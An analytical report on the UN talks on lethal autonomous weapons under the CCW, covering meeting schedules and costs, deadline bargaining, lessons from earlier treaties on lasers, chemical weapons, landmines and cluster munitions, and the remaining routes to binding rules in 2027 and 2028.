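The group of experts on autonomous weapons had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and agreed on its report on the final day. The Review Conference that followed overran its schedule by a night. Governments on both sides of the treaty question said time was short, but they drew opposite conclusions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American delegate said the group had lacked time to agree on several subjects and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year. Austria's delegate said the speed of the technology left "no more time to dwell" and wanted negotiations to begin. Both statements come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

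### Ten days a year

The group met for two five-day sessions each year. According to the *Public Announcement from the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2025), the office provides interpreters for only six hours a day, three in the morning and three in the afternoon, ending at 6 p.m. That gives delegates at most 60 hours a year in which everyone can follow the discussion.

The states that wanted a negotiating mandate also wanted more meeting days. Løvold reports that the seven states that proposed finishing a protocol within a year asked for 25 days in three sessions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who drafted the compromise, allowed 15 days a year for two years.

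| Timetable | Meeting days | Hours with interpreters, at most | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 10 a year | 60 a year | $325,400 a year |
| Seven states' proposal | 25 in 2027 | 150 | About $677,000 |
| Schialer's proposal | 15 in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | 90 a year | $442,700 a year |
| Current schedule | 10 in 2027 | 60 | $325,400 |

The prices for meetings of 10, 15 and 20 days come from the United Nations' *Estimated Costs 2026* (2025). Each additional five days costs $117,300, and the 25-day price assumes the same increase.

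The seven states would have given negotiators as many hours in one year as the group previously had in two and a half. With ten days in 2027, the group will have to write an instrument at the same pace as it wrote the elements. It would need 20 more days in 2028 to match Schialer's total of 30.

### Where the hours go

A single round of speeches can use up a day. If the 73 parties that took part in 2022 each spoke for five minutes, they would need just over six hours. In 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, saved time by dropping the general debate, going straight to the text and discouraging new ideas, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). Between sessions he also held many informal consultations, which do not count towards the 30 days.

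Procedure also takes up meeting time. A second United Nations transcript under the same title records that, at the start of the September preparatory meeting, Russia set conditions for confirming the rules. Russia would treat its agreement as void if observers such as campaign groups spoke outside their specialities or accused any state. The chair, Julien Thöni, took note of this and moved on within minutes. In 2022, the group lost two days out of five to a dispute over whether and how to meet.

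The parties to the CCW lost almost all of their annual meeting in November 2025. Three regional groups had told the UN in September that they could not find a chair, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). In October the Non-Aligned Movement nominated the Ugandan ambassador, on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one and skip the general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. Finding a president for the Review Conference was also hard, which did not surprise Varella, since some states had used procedural arguments to prevent substantial debate at earlier meetings. Two regional groups failed to supply a president, and Thöni was nominated only in June 2026, five months before the conference, which left him less time to sound out governments about a compromise.

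Delegates also need instructions from their capitals, so a diplomat who receives a new paragraph in the afternoon usually sends it home for foreign ministry lawyers and defence officials to check. When In den Bosch circulated his revised draft on 3 September, one day before the talks ended, officials had little more than a night to study it. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text the group had worked on for years.

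The final drafting often takes place in private. The calendar of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists closed meetings of the group on 4 September. In a closed meeting, a delegate can try out a concession without appearing weak, which probably speeds up the work, but outsiders have to rely on leaks to learn who asked for a deletion. When this drafting runs past 6 p.m. or moves to a side room, delegates often have no interpreters, which favours fluent English speakers.

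### The UN's cash shortage

Many governments pay their UN dues late or not in full. Only 142 of the 193 member states paid in full in 2023, UNOG reports, and in February 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to governments about the resulting shortage, in a letter that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) passed on to disarmament delegations. UNOG responded with these measures, among others:

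- It closed the building at 7 p.m. and at weekends, and charged organisers for later events.
- It wanted three weeks' notice for interpreters, up from one.
- It told bodies on the UN's regular budget that hold ten or more meetings a year to cut at least a tenth of them.

The group kept its ten days in both 2025 and 2026 despite these savings. A UN spokesperson told Swissinfo that, as far as the office knew, no official intergovernmental meeting had been cancelled because of them, but that informal meetings were at risk. In den Bosch relied heavily on informal consultations, so losing them could still hurt the CCW.

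The CCW's parties pay for its meetings, as do the parties to the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear non-proliferation. This protects the group from some of the UN's cuts, but its meetings still depend on the parties paying on time. The parties scheduled the 2026 sessions "subject to available resources" and repeated an appeal to every party to pay what it owed. Under the non-proliferation treaty, some amounts owed since 1995 were still unpaid in 2024, according to a United Nations report.

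The talks cost little by the standards of governments. The five-day Review Conference had a budget of $299,100, and the staff of the CCW's support unit cost $620,900 for 2026, according to the United Nations' *Estimated Costs* (2025). The Review Conference's draft report approved a cost estimate for the group's 2027 meetings, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). At 2025 and 2026 prices, ten days would cost $325,400. Extending that to 25 days would add about $352,000, an average of $2,750 for each of the 128 parties, although richer states pay larger shares. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request for autonomy was nearly 20,000 times the cost of 25 days of talks. Late payments can disrupt the calendar, but cost does not explain why the parties chose ten days.

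Besides paying the UN's bill, small states that want to attend have to fly in experts or rely on a few diplomats in Geneva who also cover other treaties. In August and September 2026, the annual arms trade conference, the expert group and the CCW's preparatory meeting took up three consecutive weeks, according to Reaching Critical Will's calendar. Only 85 parties took part in the short meeting of November 2025. Lesotho and Nauru did not, although both had backed the working paper calling for negotiations.

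A voluntary fund helps some delegations attend, and joint statements let others express their views without speaking. Algeria spoke for the African parties in September 2026, and Brazil for 47 states. But an absent government cannot object to a change or propose one. A 25-day timetable would have given small states more chances to influence the text, but it would also have required five weeks of staff time in a single year.

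### What research shows about deadlines

Late agreements are common even when only two people are bargaining over small sums. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988), reported four experiments with several hundred negotiations in total. Pairs of anonymous participants exchanged messages by computer and had a few minutes to divide a set of lottery tickets. If they failed to agree in time, neither received any. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Changing the prizes, or what participants knew about them, had more effect on how they divided the tickets than on when they agreed.

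One explanation is that each person waits to see whether the other will give in first. However, both players in the experiment lost everything if time ran out, whereas a government that opposes new rules at the Geneva talks keeps its weapons and its existing legal position.

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, a 1998 meta-analysis by Alice Stuhlmacher, Treena Gillespie and Matthew Champagne, found that greater time pressure led to more concessions and made agreement more likely. The effect on how people negotiated was stronger in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and weaker when the opponent was inflexible. Most of this research used short exercises with participants who had no ministry to consult. Treaty talks among 128 states in Geneva are complex and include some inflexible opponents, so the average laboratory effect probably overstates how much a deadline can influence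 them.

Evidence from real diplomacy is thinner. Marco Pinfari's *Time to Agree* (2011) compared 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts after the Cold War. Time pressure sometimes accompanied broad agreements, but the durable settlements came from talks with little or no time pressure. It was most harmful when there were many issues and the decisions were complicated. These were peace talks, often with a mediator, and mediators may set tight deadlines when talks are already going badly, so the comparison cannot prove that haste caused the later failures.

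In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks with more countries took longer. They looked only at successful talks, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that 25 days would have been enough for 128 parties.

Deadlines have also had mixed results in UN negotiations. In July 2025 a working group on cybersecurity reached consensus on time, partly by excluding or postponing proposals without broad support, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. Five months later, a working group on the biological weapons treaty failed to agree on its final report. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, announced another session for February 2026, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports.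 Delegates have less reason to make their final concessions when they expect an extension.

### Why one side can afford to wait

A simple model shows why a deadline may put pressure on only one side. Suppose some states want a treaty and one state is content with existing law. The table gives invented scores for the possible results of a conference, where ending without a mandate scores zero.

| Result | State that wants a treaty | State content with existing law |
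|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a protocol | 10 | −5 |
| Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions | 6 | −2 |
| Elaborate an instrument | 3 | 1 |
| No mandate | 0 | 0 |

Under consensus, a text passes only if every state prefers it to no agreement, however many states support it. The contented state objects to both texts that contain the word "negotiate", because it would do better with no mandate. It accepts the text that says "elaborate", and so do the treaty supporters, who get 3 from that text and 0 from no agreement.

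The supporters could instead reject the weak text and try again a year later. Suppose they lose 2 points by waiting, because more armies will have bought the weapons, while the contented state loses nothing. Let *q* be the probability that this state gives in after a year and accepts negotiations on an instrument with prohibitions, which is worth 6 points to the supporters. If it does not, they can still accept "elaborate", which is worth 3. Waiting is then worth 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*) − 2, or 1 + 3*q*, which exceeds the 3 points available now only if *q* is above two thirds. Supporters who think the probability is lower should take the weak text, and an opponent who knows this has no reason to offer more.

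A new deadline does not help the supporters in this example, because missing it hurts only them. They would do better if failure also hurt the contented state. Suppose that state expects the supporters to write a treaty elsewhere if the conference fails, and scores that outcome at −3. It would then rather accept negotiations on an instrument, at −2, than let the conference fail. But it will still hold out for "elaborate" as long as it thinks the supporters will settle for that. The threat works only if the supporters value the outside treaty at more than 3 and the contented state believes they do.

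### The last night of the Review Conference

Much of what happened on 20 and 21 November fits the model. The majority kept weakening its text as Russia objected, until Russia could accept the wording. Russia's stated position also resembles the contented state's. In September its delegate said there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions and described big advantages in autonomous weapons. EconoTimes reports that Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called it "premature" to say that the time for restrictions had come. Treaty supporters had made their impatience equally plain, so their opponents knew that another lost year would trouble them.

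Other facts fit this explanation less well. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a new mandate, that the CCW was the best forum, and that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia therefore had something to lose if the talks broke down completely, which gave the supporters some leverage, though they may have doubted that they could use it. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject outside the CCW, and France had said in September that it was ready to work on any mandate that could win consensus. Neither statement would have led Russia to expect a walkout.

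The United States also asked for a five-year mandate but settled for two. The model is consistent with this if Washington still preferred a two-year mandate to none, but it cannot predict where between two and five years the parties would settle.

The model also treats each state as a single person who can decide on the spot. When the majority put forward its two o'clock text, it was four in the morning in Moscow and eight on Friday evening in Washington. If Russia's head of delegation lacked instructions to accept negotiations, as Løvold heard, the late hour made agreement harder, since few Russian officials would have been awake to give new ones.

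The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can also gain from having no authority to concede, because the other side must then either give way or accept that the talks will fail. Delegates in the corridors suspected that Russia was using this tactic. Løvold's account fits both explanations, and only the Russian government's own messages could show which is correct.

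### Delay or a real need for time

Delay is a sensible tactic for a government that prefers the present rules. The government avoids the embarrassment of voting against a popular proposal, and the weapons may become harder to restrict in the meantime. But a request for more time does not prove this motive. The group left out several subjects that its members considered unfinished. France and Norway both wanted to negotiate, yet France listed the legal review of modified systems and the details of testing among the unfinished subjects, and Norway said some proposals had not matured in time.

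How a government wants to use meeting time can help show whether it has real technical questions or wants to delay. A government with real questions should want more meeting days soon and specialists to answer them. One that wants to delay should prefer many years with few meetings, or disputes about procedure. By this test, the American position was mixed. The delegate asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, which would speed up the work, but the United States also wanted five years and a non-binding result. Russia's procedural objections took time from the group in 2022 and disrupted the 2026 Review Conference. These objections are stronger evidence of obstruction, although Russia has consistently complained about observers and may have objected partly because it cared about that issue.

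Treaty supporters do not always want more meetings. Panama, one of the seven states that later asked for 25 days, said in September that the group should meet for at most five days a year if the new mandate only repeated the old one. Its delegate doubted that such talks were worth their cost and pointed to the crowded disarmament calendar.

### What deadlines and patience have each achieved

The argument for deadlines is that governments rarely settle difficult points while they can still postpone them. A fixed date also gives ministers a reason to deal with a subject they would otherwise leave to specialists. Events in 2026 partly support this argument. The parties had hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, but it agreed only as its last session before the Review Conference was ending. The seven states' proposal, Schialer's draft and the General Assembly committee's vote in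 favour of negotiations all came in the month or so before the conference opened.

The September deadline also affected what went into the report. Brazil pointed out that every earlier version had mentioned the weapons' reliability and predictability, and tracing how they were used, but the final one did not. Some delegations would probably have resisted these passages even with more time. But the group had to finish that week, so supporters of the passages accepted the cuts rather than lose the report.

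Defenders of slow consensus care more about who accepts the result. Singapore's delegate said in September that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using the weapons stayed out. South Korea wanted all the major states involved, and Japan stressed that the CCW's 128 parties include the major players. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating, because governments face "different security realities". On this view, a quick treaty without the states that produce the weapons could also make those states less willing to talk.

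This argument is most convincing when the major powers change their positions during the talks. The United States, which had helped keep the word "control" out of the group's earlier texts, did change its position, and in September 2026 its delegate praised the new paragraphs on control and human judgement as critical advances. Russia also accepted those paragraphs, but its delegate told the same meeting that its position on regulation "remains unchanged".

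## What earlier weapons treaties show about timing

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it soon because they expect the weapons to be harder to restrict once armies depend on them. Seven agreements that governments concluded between 1993 and 2017 provide a partial test of that expectation. Six covered weapons that armies already held or used, so deployment did not rule out an agreement, although the main users stayed out of several. Since 2025, some European governments have left treaties they joined years ago because they fear Russia.

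### The case for early rules

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early twentieth-century British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

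Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma apply to autonomous weapons. Military powers in Geneva argued that rules were premature because the technology was still developing, while treaty supporters warn that armies are already starting to depend on it.

Falling costs make this worse by giving more governments something to lose. Suppose each state that produces a weapon has a 90% chance of accepting a ban, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them accept is about 59% with five producers (0.9⁵) and about 12% with twenty. In practice, governments watch one another, so a few important acceptances might bring in many more, but a few refusals can spread the same way. Cheap weapons also reach armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states. A ban on sales to these groups does little if they can build attack drones from hobby parts and freely available software.

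Because early knowledge of a technology is poor, Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong, rather than early regulation of every technology. Governments had tried something similar at the Hague peace conference of 1899, which banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years. The American delegate, William Crozier, had opposed a permanent ban because better aircraft might one day strike precisely enough to shorten battles and spare lives. The United States now makes much the same argument about AI.

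The balloon rule came early enough, but several great powers abandoned it as aircraft became useful. When governments renewed it in 1907, France, Germany and Russia were among those that did not sign, and in 1911 Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya.

### Seven agreements compared

"Main users" in this table means the states that made, held or used the weapon most, or were most likely to.

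| Agreement | Formal negotiations | Already in wide use? | Forum | Decision rule | Did the main users join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | About 12 years | Yes, in the First World War and the Iran–Iraq war | Conference on Disarmament | Consensus | Yes, including Russia and the United States |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Under two years | No | CCW | Consensus | Yes, including China, Russia and, from 2009, the United States |
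| Landmines, 1997 | Three weeks, after 11 months of preparation | Yes | Separate conferences | Two-thirds vote allowed but not needed | No; China, India, Russia and the United States stayed out |
| Explosive remnants of war, 2003 | About a year | Yes | CCW | Consensus | Mostly, including China, India, Russia and the United States |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Two weeks, after 15 months of preparation | Yes | Separate conferences | Two-thirds vote allowed but not needed | No; China, Israel, Russia and the United States stayed out |
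| Arms trade, 2013 | Under six weeks at two conferences, after several years of preparation | Yes | UN conferences, then the General Assembly | Consensus, then a vote | Partly; China, France and Germany joined, but Russia and the United States did not |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | About four weeks | Used in war only in 1945, but nine states had arsenals | UN conference | Two-thirds vote | No; none of the nine joined |

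Most of the formal negotiations were short. The two arms trade conferences together lasted about 29 working days, close to the 30 days the group on autonomous weapons had between 2024 and 2026. The landmine and cluster munition conferences finished faster because most participants had already decided they wanted a ban. Having few meeting days therefore matters less when governments agree on their purpose.

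Most of the main users joined in the three cases that governments settled entirely by consensus, but not in the three where the rules allowed a vote from the start. Voting may not have driven them away, though. They had already resisted a ban under consensus, which is why supporters of those bans chose other forums. According to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, a small number of states that keep or use such weapons have repeatedly vetoed or stalled stronger rules.

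The list also contains only successes, which makes consensus look better than it is. In 2011 the CCW parties failed to agree on their own protocol on cluster munitions. The United States supported a draft that would have banned older models, but about fifty states rejected it because it would have given newer ones legal approval. Most of those states had already accepted the complete ban of 2008, so in this case it was supporters of strict rules who blocked the agreement.

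### Blinding lasers: a ban before wide use

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, and the ICRC held expert meetings on the subject from 1989 to 1991. Doctors explained that a laser could burn the retina instantly and that no treatment would restore the victim's sight. Governments took up the question formally in 1994, while preparing for the CCW's first Review Conference.

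The weapon was close to the market by then. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and in 1995 the Chinese manufacturer Norinco exhibited a portable one at arms fairs. The United States at first resisted a ban, partly because ordinary rangefinders and target markers can also injure eyes and it did not want enemies to accuse soldiers who used them of a crime. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. It cancelled the rifle-mounted system the following month, and on 13 October the conference in Vienna adopted the protocol.

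The text dealt with the American concern by defining the banned weapon narrowly. States may not use or transfer a laser weapon "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy cameras, even if this accidentally blinds somebody, but they must take feasible precautions to avoid it. The protocol does not ban making or owning a blinding laser, and it provides for no inspections.

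This meant that armies gave up little by accepting the ban. They had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and their own troops would have been easy targets for a portable weapon that rivals and armed groups could buy. The early timing also helped, because few officers had built plans or careers around the weapon.

The same conference also tried to tighten the CCW's rules on landmines. Delegates had the same consensus rule and three weeks but failed to agree, and they needed two more sessions in 1996 to produce modest limits. Landmines, which armies had relied on for decades, were harder to restrict than a weapon armies had barely tried. But generals also thought mines were more useful, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from timing.

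### Chemical weapons: a ban after wide use

The ban on chemical weapons is the best evidence that governments can give up a weapon they have already used and stockpiled. After the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but allowed states to keep them. Formal talks on a complete ban began in 1980 and took twelve years. Members of the resulting convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of this declared stock in July 2023.

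By the time the talks ended, the Cold War was over, troops had masks and protective suits that reduced the value of gas against a prepared army, and the superpowers had more useful weapons. The convention also gave members some assurance about one another through inspections of military sites and chemical plants, and it restricted trade in certain chemicals with states that did not join.

The ban has not been complete. International investigators concluded that Syria's forces used sarin and chlorine after the country joined in 2013. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not parties, but nearly every other government is, including those that once had the largest stockpiles. As Collingridge's dilemma implies, such a late ban is slow and expensive, but it may still be possible, especially if the weapon loses some of its military value in the meantime.

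### The arms trade treaty: blocked, then adopted by vote

The arms trade treaty restricts exports but does not ban any weapon. Governments must refuse an export if they know the buyer would use the arms for genocide or certain war crimes, and must assess other risks before approving a sale. The General Assembly began work on the treaty in 2006, with only the United States voting against. In 2009 the Obama administration agreed to support negotiations on condition that the conference decided by consensus.

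That conference met for four weeks in July 2012. On the last day the United States asked for more time, Russia and several others agreed, and the meeting ended without a treaty. The General Assembly called a second conference for March 2013, again under a consensus rule. This time the United States was ready to accept the text, but Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. One of Syria's objections was that the treaty did not ban sales to armed groups, which were then fighting its government.

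Mexico proposed going ahead anyway, arguing that the UN had no fixed definition of consensus. Russia protested, and the president of the conference accepted that the three objections had blocked adoption. Kenya and other supporters then took the unchanged text to the General Assembly, which had already asked for a prompt report on the outcome. On 2 April, five days after the conference failed, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China, India and Russia abstained.

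The vote was quick because the negotiators had already finished the text. They had written it under a consensus rule, with concessions to win over the big exporters, and those concessions stayed in the text when the decision rule changed at the last moment. The United States, which had insisted on consensus, voted in favour.

Some states changed their positions after the treaty was adopted. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020. SIPRI (2026) notes that membership is still growing slowly but that key suppliers and recipients remain outside. Members submitted 77% of the required annual reports for 2019 and 68% for 2024.

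### Leaving the landmine and cluster munition treaties

The landmine treaty was a success for many years. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a ban, and 122 of them did, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The paper also reports that 94 countries have since finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines.

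Some states outside the treaty changed their behaviour too. Apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, the United States did not use the prohibited mines. It stopped producing new ones and exported none until it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The treaty may have contributed to this, although the United States fought few wars in those years that would have required a long defensive minefield.

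Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first time any state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI. In its notice to the UN, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), the government said it had signed in 2008 hoping that other states in the region would follow. Lithuania had never owned or used cluster munitions, according to the Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails*.

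Five countries then left the landmine treaty.

| Country | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad. Poland argued in its notice that staying in the treaty put it at a "grave disadvantage" because an enemy could exploit its restraint (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, admitted there was no immediate military threat, but pointed to the long border and to how Russia was fighting in Ukraine (Stubb, *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*). He promised that Finland would keep its mines in storage in peacetime.

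Poland decided to resume producing anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War, and a deputy defence minister spoke of possible exports to Ukraine (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). By November 2026, Poland and Finland were planning to make millions of these mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

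The remaining parties could do little about it. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. The same month, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the policy limiting where US forces could use mines.

A country can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, which was at war, therefore declared that it was suspending the treaty from 18 July 2025. Mine Action Review considers that the declaration has no legal effect, and the other parties rejected it.

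The withdrawal clause thus lets a country leave while it is preparing for a war but not while it is fighting one. The CCW is only slightly stricter, requiring a year's notice instead of six months. An army would probably need that long to start manufacturing mines again. If a future protocol restricted a drone's software, an army could prepare the forbidden version during the notice period and install it on the day the withdrawal took effect.

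These withdrawals complicate the argument that governments resist limits because they depend on a weapon. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, and Finland had gone years without landmines after destroying more than a million of them. Both governments left the treaties because they feared a neighbour that had never accepted the rules. SIPRI sees a wider pattern, in which many states now refuse restraints they think could benefit an adversary.

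Fear of Russia affected countries differently. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the landmine treaty, which still has about 160 parties. The cluster munitions convention has 112 parties, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since governments adopted it in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the convention, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The convention has therefore worked among its members, but it has not protected civilians from countries that never joined.

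### When the forbidden part is software

Inspectors can weigh a stockpile of nerve gas, but they have no equivalent measurement for a drone whose autonomy depends on software. They might examine 1,000 drones on Monday and find that each one waits for an operator to pick a target. On Tuesday the army could install an update that removes this step without changing how the drones look.

Battlefield evidence is also poor. The wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or the software chose the target, particularly if the explosion destroyed its memory. By contrast, a mine left in a field proves that somebody laid it, and a doctor can recognise a laser burn on a retina.

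The physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud, who support a ban, suggested a partial remedy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. A computer would reduce the record to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the record. The army could deposit the code with an international body without revealing anything about the operation. If someone later alleged a violation, the army would hand over the record, and investigators would check that it produced the same code.

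A matching code would prove that nobody had altered the record since the deposit, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. An army could also fail to register an attack it wanted to hide. Investigators could not easily tell whether an officer who approved a target in a few seconds had given it any thought. The scheme would help a government that wanted to demonstrate its compliance more than it would expose one determined to cheat.

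Some earlier weapons treaties also have weak verification. The laser protocol has none, and members of the landmine treaty mainly report on themselves. Both could work without inspectors because, until 2022, most governments thought they would lose relatively little by keeping the rules while others broke them. Military AI is harder to regulate because verification is poor and cheating could also bring a large advantage.

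Civilian uses of AI are a smaller obstacle to binding rules than they may seem. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it allows chlorine for purifying drinking water but bans its use as a weapon. Similarly, a rule about who must choose a target would not restrict image recognition in cars and hospitals. Inspection would be harder for AI than for chemicals. Chemical inspectors concentrate on listed substances and the plants that handle them, but nobody has a similar list of dangerous software, and programmers can copy a trained model far more easily than a factory can hide tonnes of nerve agent.

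### Scholars who doubt a ban and scholars who think limits can work

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would fail. They expected automatic defences and navigation to take over more of the work in small steps, leaving no obvious line between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one. They also thought a ban could prevent improvements that would spare civilians. Like supporters of a treaty, however, they thought timing mattered, and they wanted the United States to develop shared standards early, before other countries' expectations became fixed.

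Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, warned in 2015 that the laser ban was a poor precedent. Blinding lasers had one narrow purpose and armies could easily do without them, whereas autonomous functions are useful in many kinds of weapon. Some were also already in service. She favoured international rules but doubted that a complete ban would succeed.

Human Rights Watch defended the comparison the same year in *Precedent for Preemption*, pointing out that governments had once worried that a laser ban would interfere with legitimate military lasers, and that careful drafting had solved the problem. This answers the objection about overlapping technology well but is less convincing on military value. A rangefinder remains useful without the power to blind, while a drone under heavy jamming may lose much of its usefulness if it has to wait for a person.

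Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who support regulation, also think campaigners have relied too much on earlier bans. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), they explain that a landmine is an object, whereas autonomy is a function that almost any weapon could have. They would rather require human control than list forbidden machines. That requirement could still apply as hardware changes, and much of the September 2026 text from Geneva takes this approach. But it is harder to check whether an army keeps weapons under human control than whether it owns landmines.

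Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, take a position in between. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), they compare past attempts to restrict weapons and conclude that limits on military AI are possible in some cases. Success depends on how useful and how horrifying governments consider a weapon, whether the limit is clear, whether states can check compliance, and how many states must agree. By these standards, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably have a better chance than one that also covered weapons aimed at incoming missiles, because attacks on people raise more moral concern and armies would give up less. Compliance with either ban would be hard to verify.

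### Whether deployment closes the feasibility window

Only one of the seven agreements, the ban on blinding lasers, came before its weapon was in wide use, and that weapon was of limited value. The ban is therefore not a test of whether early timing would be enough for a weapon that generals badly want. The balloon ban of 1899 suggests that it would not be.

Wide use has not prevented treaties. It may have made the main users less willing to join, as the failure to agree on mines in Vienna suggests, but the history of chemical weapons shows that they can change their minds. Agreement on chemical weapons became possible again after decades, once the weapons had become less useful and relations between the superpowers had improved. Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons could wait for similar changes, but armies would be using the weapons without specific limits in the meantime,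 and nobody can say how long the wait would be.

Earlier weapons treaties do not establish a date after which binding rules become impossible. They do support acting before armies come to depend on a particular function, because a narrow ban is easier to accept then. The best candidates for a ban are uses that have little military value or that governments fear in an enemy's hands. Armies resist bans on functions they already consider essential, such as guidance that survives jamming, because they would lose an advantage, and an earlier deadline would not change that.

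## 2027 and 2028: the routes to binding rules that remain

The expert group in Geneva has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and any party to the CCW can block it from becoming a treaty. Governments that want binding rules could also negotiate in the UN General Assembly or among themselves. Some might settle for an agreement limited to nuclear weapons, or for national laws. Even if everything goes well, a new treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely to bind any country before late 2029.

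### The calendar

| Date | Event | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN Secretary-General takes office | Nothing binding, but the office can set deadlines and draw attention |
| 1 to 5 March 2027 | Expert group, first session | Wording of the draft instrument |
| 30 August to 3 September 2027 | Expert group, second session | Wording of the draft instrument |
| 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | A political declaration |
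| Autumn 2027 | First Committee, then the full General Assembly | Whether to open treaty negotiations at the UN |
| November 2027, if the parties keep to their usual month | Annual meeting of the CCW parties | Meeting days for 2028 |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | Who directs American policy from January 2029 |
| End of 2028 | The expert group's mandate ends | Whether the instrument becomes a protocol |

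António Guterres set the best-known deadline for a treaty, the end of 2026, and leaves office as it expires. His successor can set a new date or drop the subject. The Geneva AI summit could at most produce a declaration, and the main declarations of earlier AI summits did not cover military use. Switzerland, the host, also presided over the 2026 Review Conference and could add a separate text on weapons, as France did.

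The REAIM summits had no next host when the A Coruña meeting closed. RSIS argues that the choice of host would show whether middle powers are willing to continue without China and the United States. It also says a fourth summit should work on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing another outcome document.

If the CCW parties meet to decide on a protocol in November 2028, the month of the US presidential election, the American delegation will represent a president with about two months left in office. The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons under Joe Biden and against the third under Donald Trump, so a new administration could change the US position in either direction just after the CCW mandate has ended.

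### Five routes compared

| Route | Who could block it | Who would probably join | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Any of the 128 parties | Many of the 66 parties ready to negotiate; major producers if they accept the text | Drafting starts in March 2027 |
| Treaty mandated by the General Assembly | No single state | Many of the same states, and some outside the CCW | 2028, after a vote in autumn 2027 |
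| Treaty among willing states | Nobody, but a government has to host it | The most committed supporters | 2027 |
| Agreement on human control of nuclear use | Each nuclear power, for itself | China and the United States, possibly with Britain and France | Any summit, for a political pledge |
| National law | The country's own government or parliament | One country at a time | Immediately |

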